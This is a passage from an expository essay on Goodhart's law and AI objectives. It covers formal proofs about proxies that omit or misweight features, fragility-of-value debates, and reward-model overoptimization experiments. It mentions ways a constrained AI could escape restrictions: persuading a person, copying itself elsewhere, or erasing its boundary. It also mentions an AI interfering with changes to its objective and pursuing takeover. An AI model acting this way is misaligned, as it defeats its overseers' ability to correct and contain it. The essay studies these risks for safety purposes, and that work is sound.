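The AI might also take a worse route to the same final state by first destroying all the beauty, which would immediately cut the total from 6 to 3, and then slowly increasing happiness. The theorem covers both routes because it concerns only the final state. Neth stresses that results of this kind are about the long run and imply nothing about speed without further assumptions about the route. If an AI slows down as it nears the maximum, it might take centuries to do any net harm. But people may also notice nothing wrong until the proxy has made most of its possible gain.

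*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that developers can't work out in advance where the turning point is. It also points out that an AI may ignore a feature that its developers did include in the objective. Training uses a limited set of examples, and a model can learn to rely on things that merely accompany the right answer in those examples. A vision model that learns to recognize insects from natural photographs may associate insects with leaves, and then fail when an insect appears against an unusual background. In the same way, a developer could write beauty into the objective and still get an AI that neglects it.

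Maier and colleagues suggest that the harmful case is plausibly the default under strong optimization, because better outcomes require the gap between intent and behaviour to meet narrow conditions. I think uncertainty justifies caution, but it doesn't make the harmful case likely.

Mathematically narrow conditions can still be common in practice. For instance, normal distributions are a tiny fraction of all possible distributions, but many real quantities roughly follow them.

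### When reaching the floor does harm

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell answer the question about harm with a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring the floors for now, it requires that for every amount $u$, the set of states that are within the resource limit and worth at least $u$ includes its own boundary and does not stretch to infinity in any direction. So anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction will eventually reach states that either exceed the resource limit or are worth less than $u$.

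Neth's example meets this condition. Neither feature can exceed about 4.32, because that alone would use up the budget of 20. For the total to stay above 1, neither feature can fall below about $-3.32$, because the other couldn't make up the difference.

Given Compactness, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that maximizing any proxy of this kind eventually brings the goal down to $u$ or lower, for any $u$ one cares to name, as long as an omitted feature has a low enough floor. The proof extends the earlier argument:

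1. Among all the states worth at least $u$, find the one with the highest proxy score.
2. If the omitted feature can still go lower, reduce it a little and spend the savings on a feature that the proxy mentions.
3. The new state has a higher proxy score than any state worth at least $u$, so it must be worth less than $u$.
4. An AI that maximizes the proxy will do at least as well as this new state on the proxy, so it too must end up below $u$.

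They also prove the converse. If Compactness fails, there is some proxy that an AI could maximize while the goal does not stay below some fixed level, however low the floors are.

Compactness tends to hold when each extra unit of a feature adds less value or uses more of the budget than the last, because a trade that at first raises the goal then eventually lowers it. It can fail when each unit adds the same value. In one of Neth's examples, the budget is $x + y \le 5$, the goal is $x + 2y$ and the proxy is $y$. The AI can always trade a unit of $x$ for a unit of $y$, which is worth twice as much, so maximizing the proxy also maximizes the goal. But this depends on choosing the right feature as the proxy. If the proxy were $x$, each unit of $y$ traded for $x$ would lower the goal by one, and a lower floor on $y$ would allow a greater total loss.

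Neth has two objections to using Compactness to explain why proxies fail. One is that it doesn't guarantee harm, because the floors may be too high. His example satisfies Compactness, yet an AI that starts from $(2, 2)$ and maximizes happiness leaves people better off, because beauty can't fall below its floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say that an omitted feature needs a low enough floor, but they also write that the AI's states will be "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" whichever features the proxy includes. That claim is clearly too strong when the floor is 0.

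His other objection is that Compactness excludes every goal with a limit on how bad things can get. If no state is worth less than $-100$, for example, then all affordable states are worth at least $-100$, and without the floors these stretch downwards for ever. But proxies can obviously fail even if there is a worst possible outcome. Neth shows this by replacing the goal $x + y$ with

$$G = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x+y)}},$$

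which ranks all states in the same order but always lies between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, but the AI still takes the world from $(3, 3)$ to $(4.25, 0)$, and the value still falls, from about 0.998 to 0.986. The fall looks small only because the formula squeezes all good states close to 1. Some philosophers also have independent reasons to want bounded goals, since unbounded ones cause problems for decisions under uncertainty.

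### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Minimal Balance, one of two conditions Neth proposes to replace Compactness, requires that in every best possible state, at least one omitted feature is above its floor. Maximizing the proxy puts every omitted feature at its floor, so if Minimal Balance holds, the AI can't end up in a best possible state.

This condition gives the correct result in both examples. The happiness example satisfies it because the best state has 3.32 units of beauty. The constant-returns example with $y$ as the proxy does not, because with floors at 0 the best state has no $x$.

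Neth supports Minimal Balance by imagining the features as parties bargaining over a fixed stock of resources. The proxy is the deal that a few of them would make among themselves, and it would be surprising if the fairest deal for everyone gave the absent parties nothing. This argument is reasonable when the proxy omits many important features, but weaker when it omits only a few trivial ones.

Minimal Balance shows only that people could have done better. It holds in the happiness example whether the world starts at $(3, 3)$ or $(2, 2)$, so it doesn't determine whether people end up worse or better off than they started. Neth uses a stronger condition, **Actual Balance**, to identify the cases where they end up worse off. It requires that some omitted feature is above its floor today, and that every possible state with that feature at its floor is worse than today's state. If both parts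 hold, maximizing the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than if the AI had done nothing.

At $(3, 3)$, beauty is above its floor and the world is worth 6, while the best state without beauty is worth only 4.25. Actual Balance therefore holds, and the AI does harm. At $(2, 2)$, the world is worth only 4, so a state without beauty can be an improvement. Actual Balance fails, and the AI does some good. In this example, the condition holds exactly when the starting point is worth more than 4.25.

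Both conditions also work for goals that have a worst possible outcome. Actual Balance depends only on how states rank, and Minimal Balance only on which states are best, so replacing $x + y$ with the squeezed version above changes neither. People who doubt that value can have a precise numerical scale can therefore accept both conditions.

The two conditions correspond to two ways of measuring the damage. Neth defines the ideal proxy loss as how much worse the final state is than the best possible state, and the actual proxy loss as how much worse it is than the starting state. In the example, the ideal loss is 2.40, and the actual loss is 1.75 from $(3, 3)$ and $-0.25$ from $(2, 2)$. The ideal loss is also the most value worth giving up to discover the true goal and maximize that instead.

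Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because if an AI will push every omitted feature to its minimum, saying that this would be worse than today is nearly the same as saying that the AI will do harm. But it does make clear that people who disagree about a particular AI should argue about whether its objective omits anything so important that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. Neth finds the condition plausible because the world is already somewhat well-rounded, and radical change is risky for anyone who can't measure everything that matters. It is less plausible when the present is very bad. For example, a patient who will otherwise die within a week has little to lose from a treatment that ignores her comfort.

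### What greater reach changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell treat the floors as fixed, but the lowest level to which an AI can push something depends on how powerful the AI is. A recommender system can fill a feed with a single kind of video, but its users still have books, friends and other websites. An AI that controlled every source of information could reduce the diversity of what people see much further.

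Neth's example shows how much the floor matters. The table gives the state an AI will reach if it maximizes happiness, for different limits on how far it can lower beauty.

| Lowest possible beauty | Final happiness (the proxy) | Final total (the goal) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 |
| −2 | 4.30 | 2.30 |
| −5 | 4.32 | −0.68 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 |

Lowering the floor from 0 to $-10$ raises the proxy by only about 0.07, but it lowers the goal by almost 10. With a floor of 0, the AI improves the world that started at $(2, 2)$, but with a floor below about $-0.26$, the same AI with the same objective makes it worse. This fits the finding of Marklund and colleagues that even a poor proxy can help if something constrains the agent enough.

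The argument also depends on the AI being willing to sacrifice an enormous amount of everything else to improve its proxy score in the second decimal place. An AI content with 98% of the highest possible score would have little reason to push beauty below 0, however much power it had.

More power could also help people, because a powerful AI may be able to enlarge the budget. Suppose new technology raises the budget in the example from 20 to 1,000 and the floor on beauty stays at 0. The AI that maximizes happiness now ends up at about $(9.96, 0)$. This is much better than the 6 people had at $(3, 3)$, but much worse than the 17.9 they could have had. Actual Balance no longer holds, and the AI does good, because there is now enough happiness to make up for the missing beauty.

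This rescue works only if one feature can make up for another. If the goal were the smaller of $x$ and $y$, a world without beauty would be worth 0 however much happiness it contained, and no budget would be large enough. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that the goal rises with every feature, which this one doesn't, but the proof that omitted features fall to their floors needs that assumption only for the proxy.) Real features probably include some that others can make up for and some that they can't. People might accept less varied entertainment in return for much better health, but no amount of entertainment would make up for a lack of oxygen. Developers are unlikely to forget oxygen, but an objective may omit something equally essential that nobody thought of, perhaps because it has never been scarce.

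An AI with greater reach also takes the world into states where old correlations fail. In a group of towns that differ mainly in wealth, the poorest might be at $(1, 1)$, others at $(2, 2)$ and the richest at $(3, 3)$. The total in these towns is always exactly twice the happiness, so happiness predicts it perfectly. Extrapolating from their records would give a total of 8.5 for a town with a happiness of 4.25, but the AI's town has that happiness and a total of only 4.25.

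The records were accurate, but they came from towns with unspent budget, where beauty and happiness could rise together. If an AI could only make towns richer, this pattern would hold and happiness would be an excellent proxy. An AI that can also remove beauty to increase happiness will break the pattern. Manheim and Garrabrant would call this a change in regime, with the boundary at the point where the budget runs out. Neth suggests that the pressure on omitted features explains more generally why correlations disappear under optimization. The proof applies even when the proxy includes nothing that people value. If people care only about $x$ and an AI maximizes $y$ because the two have always gone together, then $x$ is an omitted feature, and the AI will reduce it to its minimum.

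The model covers only proxies that leave features out. A proxy can also include every feature but weight them wrongly, and the theorem about floors doesn't apply to that case.

### Changing the proxy along the way

If a proxy works well near the starting point and badly further away, one remedy is to replace it before it goes wrong. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examine this remedy and a simpler one, which is to forbid the AI to change anything its objective omits. Under that rule, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. In Neth's example, an AI that starts from $(2, 2)$ and must keep beauty at 2 can raise happiness to 4, which increases the total from 4 to 6. But to follow the rule, the AI has to avoid affecting many features that nobody has listed for it.

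To study updating, they let a person look at the state of the world at regular intervals and decide whether to keep the proxy, replace it or switch the AI off. These checks alone guarantee nothing, because in the worst case the AI might destroy a huge amount of beauty for a tiny gain in happiness before the person could react. The only completely safe choice is then to switch it off immediately. They therefore add the assumption that the AI is *efficient*, meaning that it reduces a feature the proxy omits only when this lets it increase one the proxy includes.

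The person then needs to know which features to put in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of feature $i$ as

$$\frac{\partial G / \partial s_i}{\partial C / \partial s_i},$$

which is the value of a little more of the feature divided by what it costs. They prove that if the proxy contains the most sensitive features, weighted as the goal weights them, then an efficient AI that raises the proxy will also raise the goal, provided that it stays close enough to where it started. When it has moved too far, the person works out the sensitivities again and gives it a new proxy.

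Suppose the AI in Neth's example has been maximizing happiness and has reached $(4, 2)$. An extra unit of either feature is worth the same, but an extra unit of happiness now takes four times as many resources, so beauty has four times the sensitivity. The person should therefore tell the AI to maximize beauty instead, which will move it back towards the best state at $(3.32, 3.32)$. The two sensitivities are equal there, and the person has to stop the AI. Otherwise it will continue to $(0, 4.25)$ and eliminate happiness, just as maximizing happiness would have eliminated beauty.

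With more than two features, the person can combine the two remedies. At each step, the person gives the AI a proxy that contains only the most and least sensitive features. The AI holds everything else constant and moves resources from where they do the least good to where they do the most. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to the best possible state, given Compactness and some conditions on the shapes of the goal and the cost.

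These guarantees hold only if the AI changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks on it. Someone who reviews the proxy once a month can't steer an AI that gets from $(3, 3)$ to $(4.25, 0)$ in an afternoon. The AI must also not interfere with the person's attempts to change its objective.

Neth objects that people use a proxy because they lack the measurements that updating it requires. The features that the proxy should contain change as the world changes, so people would have to be able to measure all of them. To calculate the sensitivities, they would need to know how much each feature contributes to the goal, which means measuring the goal. They would also need to measure the other features to hold them constant. If they could do all this, it isn't clear why they would use a proxy. He adds that the proof of convergence relies on Compactness, which he has already rejected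 as too strict.

The objection is very strong against the full procedure, but a cruder version may require less knowledge. In the two-feature example, the person at $(4, 2)$ only needs to know that beauty has become more urgent than happiness, not that it is exactly four times as sensitive. People can often make such comparisons between things they can't quantify. Neth accepts that changing a proxy over time can sometimes prevent it from failing, and his suggestion of stopping whenever things get worse requires only a sense of the overall direction. But an AI can't maximize beauty without some measure of it, so people who roughly judge that beauty now matters more still need to find another proxy. Updating the proxy also won't protect a feature if nobody realizes that it is declining.

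## How exact an objective must be to survive unlimited optimization

Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in 2009 that human values are fragile, meaning that leaving just one out of an AI's objective could make the future lose nearly all its worth. He imagined a mind with almost all human values but no equivalent of boredom, which would find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Another wants the feeling of discovery or love but doesn't care whether the discovery or the loved one is real. A third has no consciousness, so great things happen but nobody enjoys them.

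Yudkowsky claimed that there is more than one fatal small error, not that all small errors are fatal. In a passage that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes in *An even deeper atheism*, he also made the broader claim that the value of what the AI creates falls off rapidly once someone starts to alter an exact thousand-byte definition of worthwhile happiness. A single example can show that some small error is ruinous, but to show that small errors usually are, one also has to know which errors are likely.

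### When one wrong state is enough

Cross and colleagues prove several versions of the narrower claim. In their model, researchers check that an AI's value function $M$ is close enough to the human value function $G$ before letting the AI optimize the world. As the power $k$ grows, the Boltzmann optimizer gradually concentrates probability on the states with the highest $M$. Another optimizer puts all the probability on a single state with the highest $M$ as soon as $k$ is above zero.

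They call $M$ *$\eta$-catastrophic* for $G$ if, for every optimizer $\Omega$ and every starting distribution $p$ that gives all states some chance,

$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\ \mathbb{E}_{\Omega_k(M,p)}[G(x)] \le \eta.$$

In other words, unlimited power eventually brings the expected human value down to $\eta$ or below, whatever method the AI uses and wherever the world starts. If $\eta$ is the lowest value of any state, $M$ is simply called catastrophic. This definition is strict. If an AI's value function gives its top score to both a paradise and a disaster, it doesn't count as catastrophic, because an optimizer might settle on the paradise instead of the disaster.

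In the simplest setting there are finitely many states, all values lie between 0 and 1, and the researchers guarantee that $G$ and $M$ differ on at most a fraction $\beta$ of the states. Cross and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Turning one train slows it down, and turning both makes them crash.

| Setting of the switches | Human value | AI's value |
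|---|---:|---:|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The AI agrees with people about three of the four states, so it passes any test that allows disagreement on a quarter of them. If all four start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimizer causes the crash 25% of the time at $k = 0$, 70% of the time at $k = 10$ and 99% of the time at $k = 50$.

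The same construction works in any finite world where people value some states more than others but regard none as perfect. Changing the worst state's score in the human value function $G$ to 1 produces a catastrophic objective that differs from $G$ in only one state. A test strict enough to exclude this objective would allow no disagreement with $G$.

If people do regard some states as perfect, a catastrophic $M$ must be wrong about every one of them too, because otherwise a perfect state would share the top score. With $r$ perfect states out of $N$, and at least three different levels of human value, a catastrophic value function can pass the test exactly when $\beta \ge (r+1)/N$. The more states people regard as perfect, the more error the test can allow without letting a catastrophic value function pass.

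The number of states grows very quickly. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings. Suppose their human values are spread evenly from 0 to 0.9, and the AI agrees with people about all of them except one crash, which is worth 0 and which it scores at 1. Its value function is then wrong about fewer than one setting in a million. This is how a Boltzmann optimizer performs if all the settings start out equally likely:

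| Power $k$ | Chance of the crash | Expected human value |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | about 0% | 0.45 |
| 25 | 0.03% | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.6% | 0.87 |
| 75 | 10% | 0.79 |
| 100 | 65% | 0.31 |
| 150 | 99.8% | 0.002 |

At $k = 50$, the AI has nearly doubled the expected value, so its operators would have little reason to complain. With three times as much power, it almost always causes the crash.

Cross and colleagues also consider continuous worlds, in which a state is a point in an $n$-dimensional cube. The coordinates could be the positions of a fixed number of atoms. Both value functions are continuous and take every value from 0 to 1. They sample states from a probability density and guarantee that the probability of $M$ being wrong by more than $\alpha$ is below $\beta$. However small they make $\alpha$ and $\beta$, some catastrophic value function still satisfies this guarantee.

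The proof adds a thin spike to $G$ at the worst possible state, so that $M$ reaches 1 there, and makes smaller changes elsewhere. If the test detects the spike, a thinner one will pass. Testing the worst state would exclude a fully catastrophic $M$ if there is only one worst state, but for any positive level of human value, optimizing some value functions would still push human value below it.

None of this shows that training would produce such a value function. Cross and colleagues describe their own spike as "not particularly natural" and expect that, under a strong test, the most natural proxies would be well aligned with people. Calculating the probability of a disaster would require knowing how likely training is to arrive at each function. Some evidence suggests that machine learning favours simple functions, which might make an isolated spike unlikely. But a function's simplicity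 depends on the language used to describe it, and the choice of language can make the probability of any particular function as high or as low as one likes.

### Objectives that leave nothing out

A developer might hope to avoid the worst errors by making the AI care about everything people care about. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied objectives that omit some attributes people value. In their third setting, Cross and colleagues study objectives that include every attribute but weigh them differently than people do, which they call tradeoff proxies. Human value and the AI's value function are both continuous functions of the same list of attributes, and both rise with each attribute.

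Their example is an AI that manages a restaurant and has accurate data on the two things it cares about, the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, it can buy better ingredients and serve fewer meals, or buy cheaper ones and serve more. If it gives enough weight to the number of meals, it could serve as many as possible and give up satisfaction entirely, even though it cares about both.

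The frontier is the set of states where no attribute can rise without another falling. By the theorem, if the set of possible states is bounded, an $\eta$-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some state on the frontier is worth $\eta$ or less to people. Every state on the frontier, including the worst one, maximizes some tradeoff proxy. But the AI will at least reach the frontier, so it won't waste anything that could have improved one attribute without lowering the others.

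For this reason, tradeoff proxies are rarely catastrophic in the full sense. That would require the worst possible state to lie on the frontier, so every other state would have to be better than it in some respect and worse in another. The restaurant has no such state, because serving fewer meals at the same low level of satisfaction would be worse still. Cross and colleagues say that sets of states containing such a state are possible but not very natural.

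Neth's example of happiness and beauty shows how much a wrong weight can reduce the value an AI achieves. The goal is to maximize happiness plus beauty, $x + y$, within the budget $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Suppose the AI instead maximizes $wx + y$, counting each unit of happiness $w$ times.

| Weight on happiness | Happiness | Beauty | Total (the goal) |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
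| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 5 | 4.06 | 1.74 | 5.80 |
| 10 | 4.18 | 0.86 | 5.05 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0.00 | 4.25 |

Doubling the weight on happiness loses less than 3% of the achievable value, even though the AI optimizes as hard as possible. The weight would have to be wrong by a factor of 19 to do as much damage as ignoring beauty completely. In this example, value isn't fragile to small errors in the weights.

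A short calculation shows why an AI can be nearly right about every setting of the switches and cause a disaster, while one with the wrong weights does little harm. Suppose $M$ is never wrong by more than $\varepsilon$ in any state the AI can reach. Let $m$ be the state that the AI ranks highest and $g$ the state that is best for people. Then

$$G(m) \ \ge\ M(m) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ M(g) - \varepsilon \ \ge\ G(g) - 2\varepsilon.$$

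So people can lose at most $2\varepsilon$ from unlimited optimization. To survive it, an objective has to be approximately right everywhere, but it doesn't have to be exact. The railway AI's average error is less than one in a million, but its error about the crash is 1, the largest possible.

This standard is demanding because random testing can easily miss the largest error. The largest error may also grow with the AI's reach. If an objective values happiness 1% too highly, the mistake is trivial while happiness can't exceed 4. If the AI finds a way to raise happiness to a million, the same mistake adds 10,000 units, which could outweigh everything else.

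### How much power is too much

*Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) calls the most extreme form of the fragility claim "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law". Its weak version is that virtually any goal specification will result in human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. This version is weak because it doesn't specify how much optimization is too much. It is unrelated to El-Mhamdi and Hoang's weak Goodhart's law, in which optimization only stops helping.

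*Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* contrasts this with a uniform version, in which a single level of power is dangerous for virtually every goal. The twenty railway switches, with a crash in place of extinction, show how the first version can hold while the uniform one fails. The AI that scores the crash at 1 becomes more likely than not to cause it at a power of about 94. An AI that scores the crash at 0.91, barely above the best safe setting, reaches that point only at about 740. The power required grows without limit as the crash's score approaches 0.9. So each AI of this kind is dangerous at some level of power, but no single level is dangerous for all of them. For a finite list of such AIs, the uniform version would hold at the largest threshold on the list, but that threshold might be far higher than the one for the AI that someone actually builds.

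A quantitative version would describe how the outcome depends on the goal specification and the AI's power to pursue it. For the first railway AI, more power stops helping at about $k = 47$. At about 94, people are no better off than if the switches had been left alone, and by 150 they have lost almost everything. Nobody knows these numbers for a real system, but the gap between the first two would determine how long operators had to notice that things were getting worse and correct the objective.

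Kovarik and colleagues take no position on whether the weak version is true, but they set out a typical four-step argument for it. First, attempts to specify human values will be imperfect, because concepts such as "happiness" and "being alive" are hard to define in terms of fundamental physics. Second, an AI with a misspecified goal has a reason to disrupt its environment, since almost anything can serve as a resource. Third, enough disruption kills people, who depend on their bodies and surroundings. Fourth, restrictions won't stop a sufficiently powerful AI.

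They illustrate the last step with a robot ordered to stay inside a chalk circle. The robot could persuade a person to act for it, upload a copy of itself to a nearby computer, or rub out the chalk. It could also do something nobody had thought of.

Kovarik and colleagues then ask what a mathematical model would need in order to test this argument. To test the first step, the model can't label actions as "help" or "harm", because the AI would no longer face the difficulty of telling them apart. The AI must also be able to take apart almost anything in the model, some outcomes must represent extinction, and the AI must have some realistic way around its restrictions. Each requirement makes the model harder to solve. An experiment might avoid the mathematics, but it might also require building the kind of AI that the argument is about. They conclude that, if the danger is real, current scientific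 methods might not be able to detect it.

The railway example fails these requirements because the crash is one of the labelled states and the AI can only set switches. The theorem it illustrates still holds, but this limits what the theorem can contribute. If Kovarik and colleagues are right, the lack of a proof that AI is dangerous is weak evidence that it is safe, and existing proofs in simple models are weak evidence that it isn't. Their argument leaves open the more modest approach of dividing the question into parts and studying each in a model simple enough to solve.

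### The information a safe objective needs

Marklund and colleagues study one such part by asking how much a designer must tell an AI about human preferences to make its objective safe. In their model, the designer fixes a proxy, and the AI then learns everything about its environment and chooses the policy that maximizes the proxy. They measure the information in the proxy by its mutual information with the true reward, $\mathbb{I}(G;M)$, which can't exceed the number of bits in the designer's message.

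Marklund and colleagues compare a robot controlled by a random, untrained neural network with a superintelligent robot that maximizes a random reward function. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. The second will rearrange the world into whatever scores highly under its reward function, and people would probably hate the result. Let $\overline V$ be the expected value of optimizing the best reward function that contains no information about human preferences or the environment, and let $\overline\sigma$ be the standard deviation of that value. They have in mind cases where both are close to zero and the safety threshold $V^\dagger$ is well above them.

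The theorem also depends on how attainable each outcome is. The attainability of an outcome is the probability that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments the AI might face. Let $a$ be the highest attainability of any outcome. If the AI is to perform at or above the safety threshold, then

$$\mathbb{I}(G;M) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{a}\; d_{\mathrm{KL}}\!\left(\mathrm{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bern}(\overline V + \overline\sigma/2)\right).$$

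Here $\mathrm{Bern}(q)$ is a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, and $d_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the KL divergence between the two coins. This divergence grows with the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. The factor $1/a$ appears because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the designer has to supply something like a list of a million safe outcomes before the AI can expect to find one it can bring about.

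The result requires two strong conditions. The true rewards of different outcomes must be independent draws from the same distribution, so that learning that one outcome is bad gives no information about any other. What people value must also be unrelated to what the AI can attain.

Marklund and colleagues apply the bound to an AI that writes software for a company. They suggest that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes, which would make a safe objective prohibitively long. But the bound depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on the length of a full description. With a safety threshold of 0.5 and $\overline V + \overline\sigma/2 = 0.001$, the KL factor is only about 4 bits. Even if no outcome had more than a one in a billion chance of being attainable, the bound would be about 500 megabytes, which a designer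 could easily supply. The bound is prohibitive only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, which they may be, since almost every conceivable arrangement of the world is noise.

The assumption of independence is the larger problem. People know that any future in which everyone is dead is bad, and this covers an enormous number of outcomes. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to outcomes that come in groups, where every member of a group has the same value and different groups are independent. The bound is the same, except that $a$ is now the highest attainability of any group. They argue that this may not help, because similar outcomes may be about equally attainable. In the extreme case, an AI can bring about either every outcome in a group or none of them.

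This is plausible for small groups of nearly identical outcomes but much less so for broad ones. An AI that runs a power grid can't choose exactly which sensor readings it will see next year, but it can probably bring about some future in which the lights stay on and nobody gets hurt. The attainability of that whole group of futures is close to 1, so with the numbers above, the bound falls to about 4 bits. With a bound that low, the theorem no longer gives a reason to think a short objective unsafe, though it doesn't show that one would be safe. The strength of the result therefore depends on how far an AI can generalize from what its designer tells it about human preferences, which Marklund and colleagues largely leave to future work.

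Even a designer who could supply enough information might not get an AI that pursues the objective. Maier and colleagues question the common assumption that reinforcement learning produces agents that aim to maximize their reward.

### Which small differences matter

Katja Grace (2022) objects in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that Yudkowsky's examples all involve particular kinds of small difference. A mind with no boredom lacks a whole component of human values, which is a small difference only if we count components. It doesn't follow that a mind with slightly less boredom than people have would also create a worthless future. Neth's example supports this distinction between omitting a value and underweighting it, since ignoring beauty loses 36% of the achievable value, while undervaluing it by half loses less than 3%.

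The objection refutes the claim that small differences in general are ruinous. It is less reassuring about any particular AI, because a developer can't choose which small error training will leave. In the railway example, changing one number out of four was enough. Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply to Grace's whole list of objections that existing work already answers them or that a slight change to the argument for AI risk avoids them. The argument doesn't need small differences to be ruinous if developers are bad enough at giving AIs the goals they intend, since the resulting differences would then be large.

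In 2022, AI safety researcher Alex Turner used his brother as an example to raise a different objection to the argument that imperfect values lead to ruin. His brother cares about him, but surely not in a way that matches Turner's values perfectly. Turner still thinks that if his brother became a superintelligent dictator, the future would contain much of what Turner values. Either his brother's care is perfect after all, or his brother would create a worthless world, or the argument is wrong. Turner finds the last option the most believable.

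One might object that evolution made people care about their relatives, and that developers have nothing comparable to rely on. Turner answers that evolution explains how this care arose but not why it would survive greater intelligence. If optimization magnifies every imperfection in an agent's values, it should magnify the imperfections in this care too. He adds that an agent who cares about his brother wouldn't compare a trillion plans and carry out the one with the highest score, because he would foresee that such a search tends to find plans that only look good.

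The argument relies on introspection about a situation nobody has been in, and Turner later described his own presentation of it as somewhat confused. But it does identify a real gap in the theorems, because Cross et al. and Marklund et al. both assume an agent that maximizes a fixed function. Someone who wants his brother's own wishes to come true can treat an objection as a reason to stop, even if he misunderstood those wishes at first. An AI with that disposition might be safe despite an imperfect picture of human values. But Arbital's brain scan example showed that the disposition has to persist after the AI believes it has nothing left to learn from people.

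Values might also saturate, meaning that an agent gets nearly everything it wants from limited resources and gains little from more. An AI that can get 99% of its maximum score from a single city has a much weaker reason to take over the planet than one whose score doubles whenever its resources do. This could prevent a disaster if the AI's power is limited, but an AI with unlimited power that maximizes its score will still pursue the last 1% if nothing it values stands in the way. If only some of its values saturate, the others will determine how it uses the remaining resources.

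### Whether other people would pass

Carlsmith traces the fragility argument to extremal Goodhart and applies it to people. The argument has no minimum size for the difference between two sets of values. People's values differ too, so if small differences ruin everything, most people are as dangerous to one another as a misaligned AI would be.

Differences between people's values are easy to find. Some of Carlsmith's friends approve of futures that Yudkowsky considers worthless, such as endless repetition of the best experience or a happy life in a simulation. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, while negative utilitarians care only about reducing suffering. Members of the two groups often think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power the classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and the negative utilitarians would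 empty it.

Carlsmith also quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city. A passenger's choice of train matters a great deal, but only after the lines split.

People might come to agree if they thought about their values for long enough, because they have similar bodies, genes and upbringings that AIs don't share. Carlsmith replies that nobody has shown these similarities are enough, and that the expected agreement is a strong and convenient empirical hypothesis. Many people also want good things mainly for themselves and their families, and two complete egoists could agree about every fact and still want different worlds.

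One can reject the conclusion and hold that a decent stranger with unlimited power would create a good world. Carlsmith himself thinks a great many people would do far better than an AI that fills the universe with paperclips. If so, values can differ somewhat without ruining everything, and showing that an AI's objective is imperfect is not enough to show that the outcome would be terrible. Those who fear an unopposed AI have to show that its values would differ from human values by more than people's values differ from one another, or in worse ways. That may well be true of an AI without human biology, but it is a claim about what training produces, and a theorem about arbitrary small errors cannot establish it.

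If the conclusion is right, giving an AI human values would no longer be a solution, because an AI that perfectly served one person could be a disaster for nearly everyone else. A person's values also change after reading a book or falling in love, so people would have reason to distrust their own future selves. Carlsmith says the argument leads in this direction but doesn't endorse it. Anyone who accepts the conclusion should worry less about whose values the AI has and more about unlimited power, which would be dangerous in anyone's hands.

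People with different values mostly live together in peace, but laws, incentives and other people restrain them, and nobody has ever had the power to rearrange the world without others' consent. We therefore can't infer from their coexistence how exact an AI's objective must be when nothing restrains it.

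## What experiments on AI systems show about over-optimization

To see whether a proxy fails in a real AI system, an experimenter needs a better measure of the goal, one that isn't used in the optimization. Human judgement would be the natural choice, but thousands of careful judgements are expensive, so most experimenters use a cheaper substitute.

### Gold scores and proxy scores

In the best-known experiment, from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model instead of people to score a language model's answers. They treated the scores from this "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters, as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they optimized a language model against a proxy and recorded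 its scores from both the proxy and the gold model. The models belong to the GPT-3 generation, so the exact numbers are out of date, but the design is still in use.

They optimized in two ways. In best-of-$n$ selection, the language model writes $n$ answers and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the language model step by step so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Both methods move the model's behaviour away from where it began. Gao and colleagues measured the distance $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the original. For best-of-$n$, the divergence depends only on $n$:

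$$d^2 = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

As $d$ grew, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. The gain in gold score over the original model followed two simple curves, one for best-of-$n$ and one for reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

Each method has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Roughly, $\alpha$ is how much the gold score initially rises per unit of distance, and $\beta$ is how quickly that gain shrinks. With best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, it returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

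The table uses made-up coefficients, $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$, to show what the best-of-$n$ curve implies.

| Answers compared | Distance $d$ | Gain in gold score |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 |
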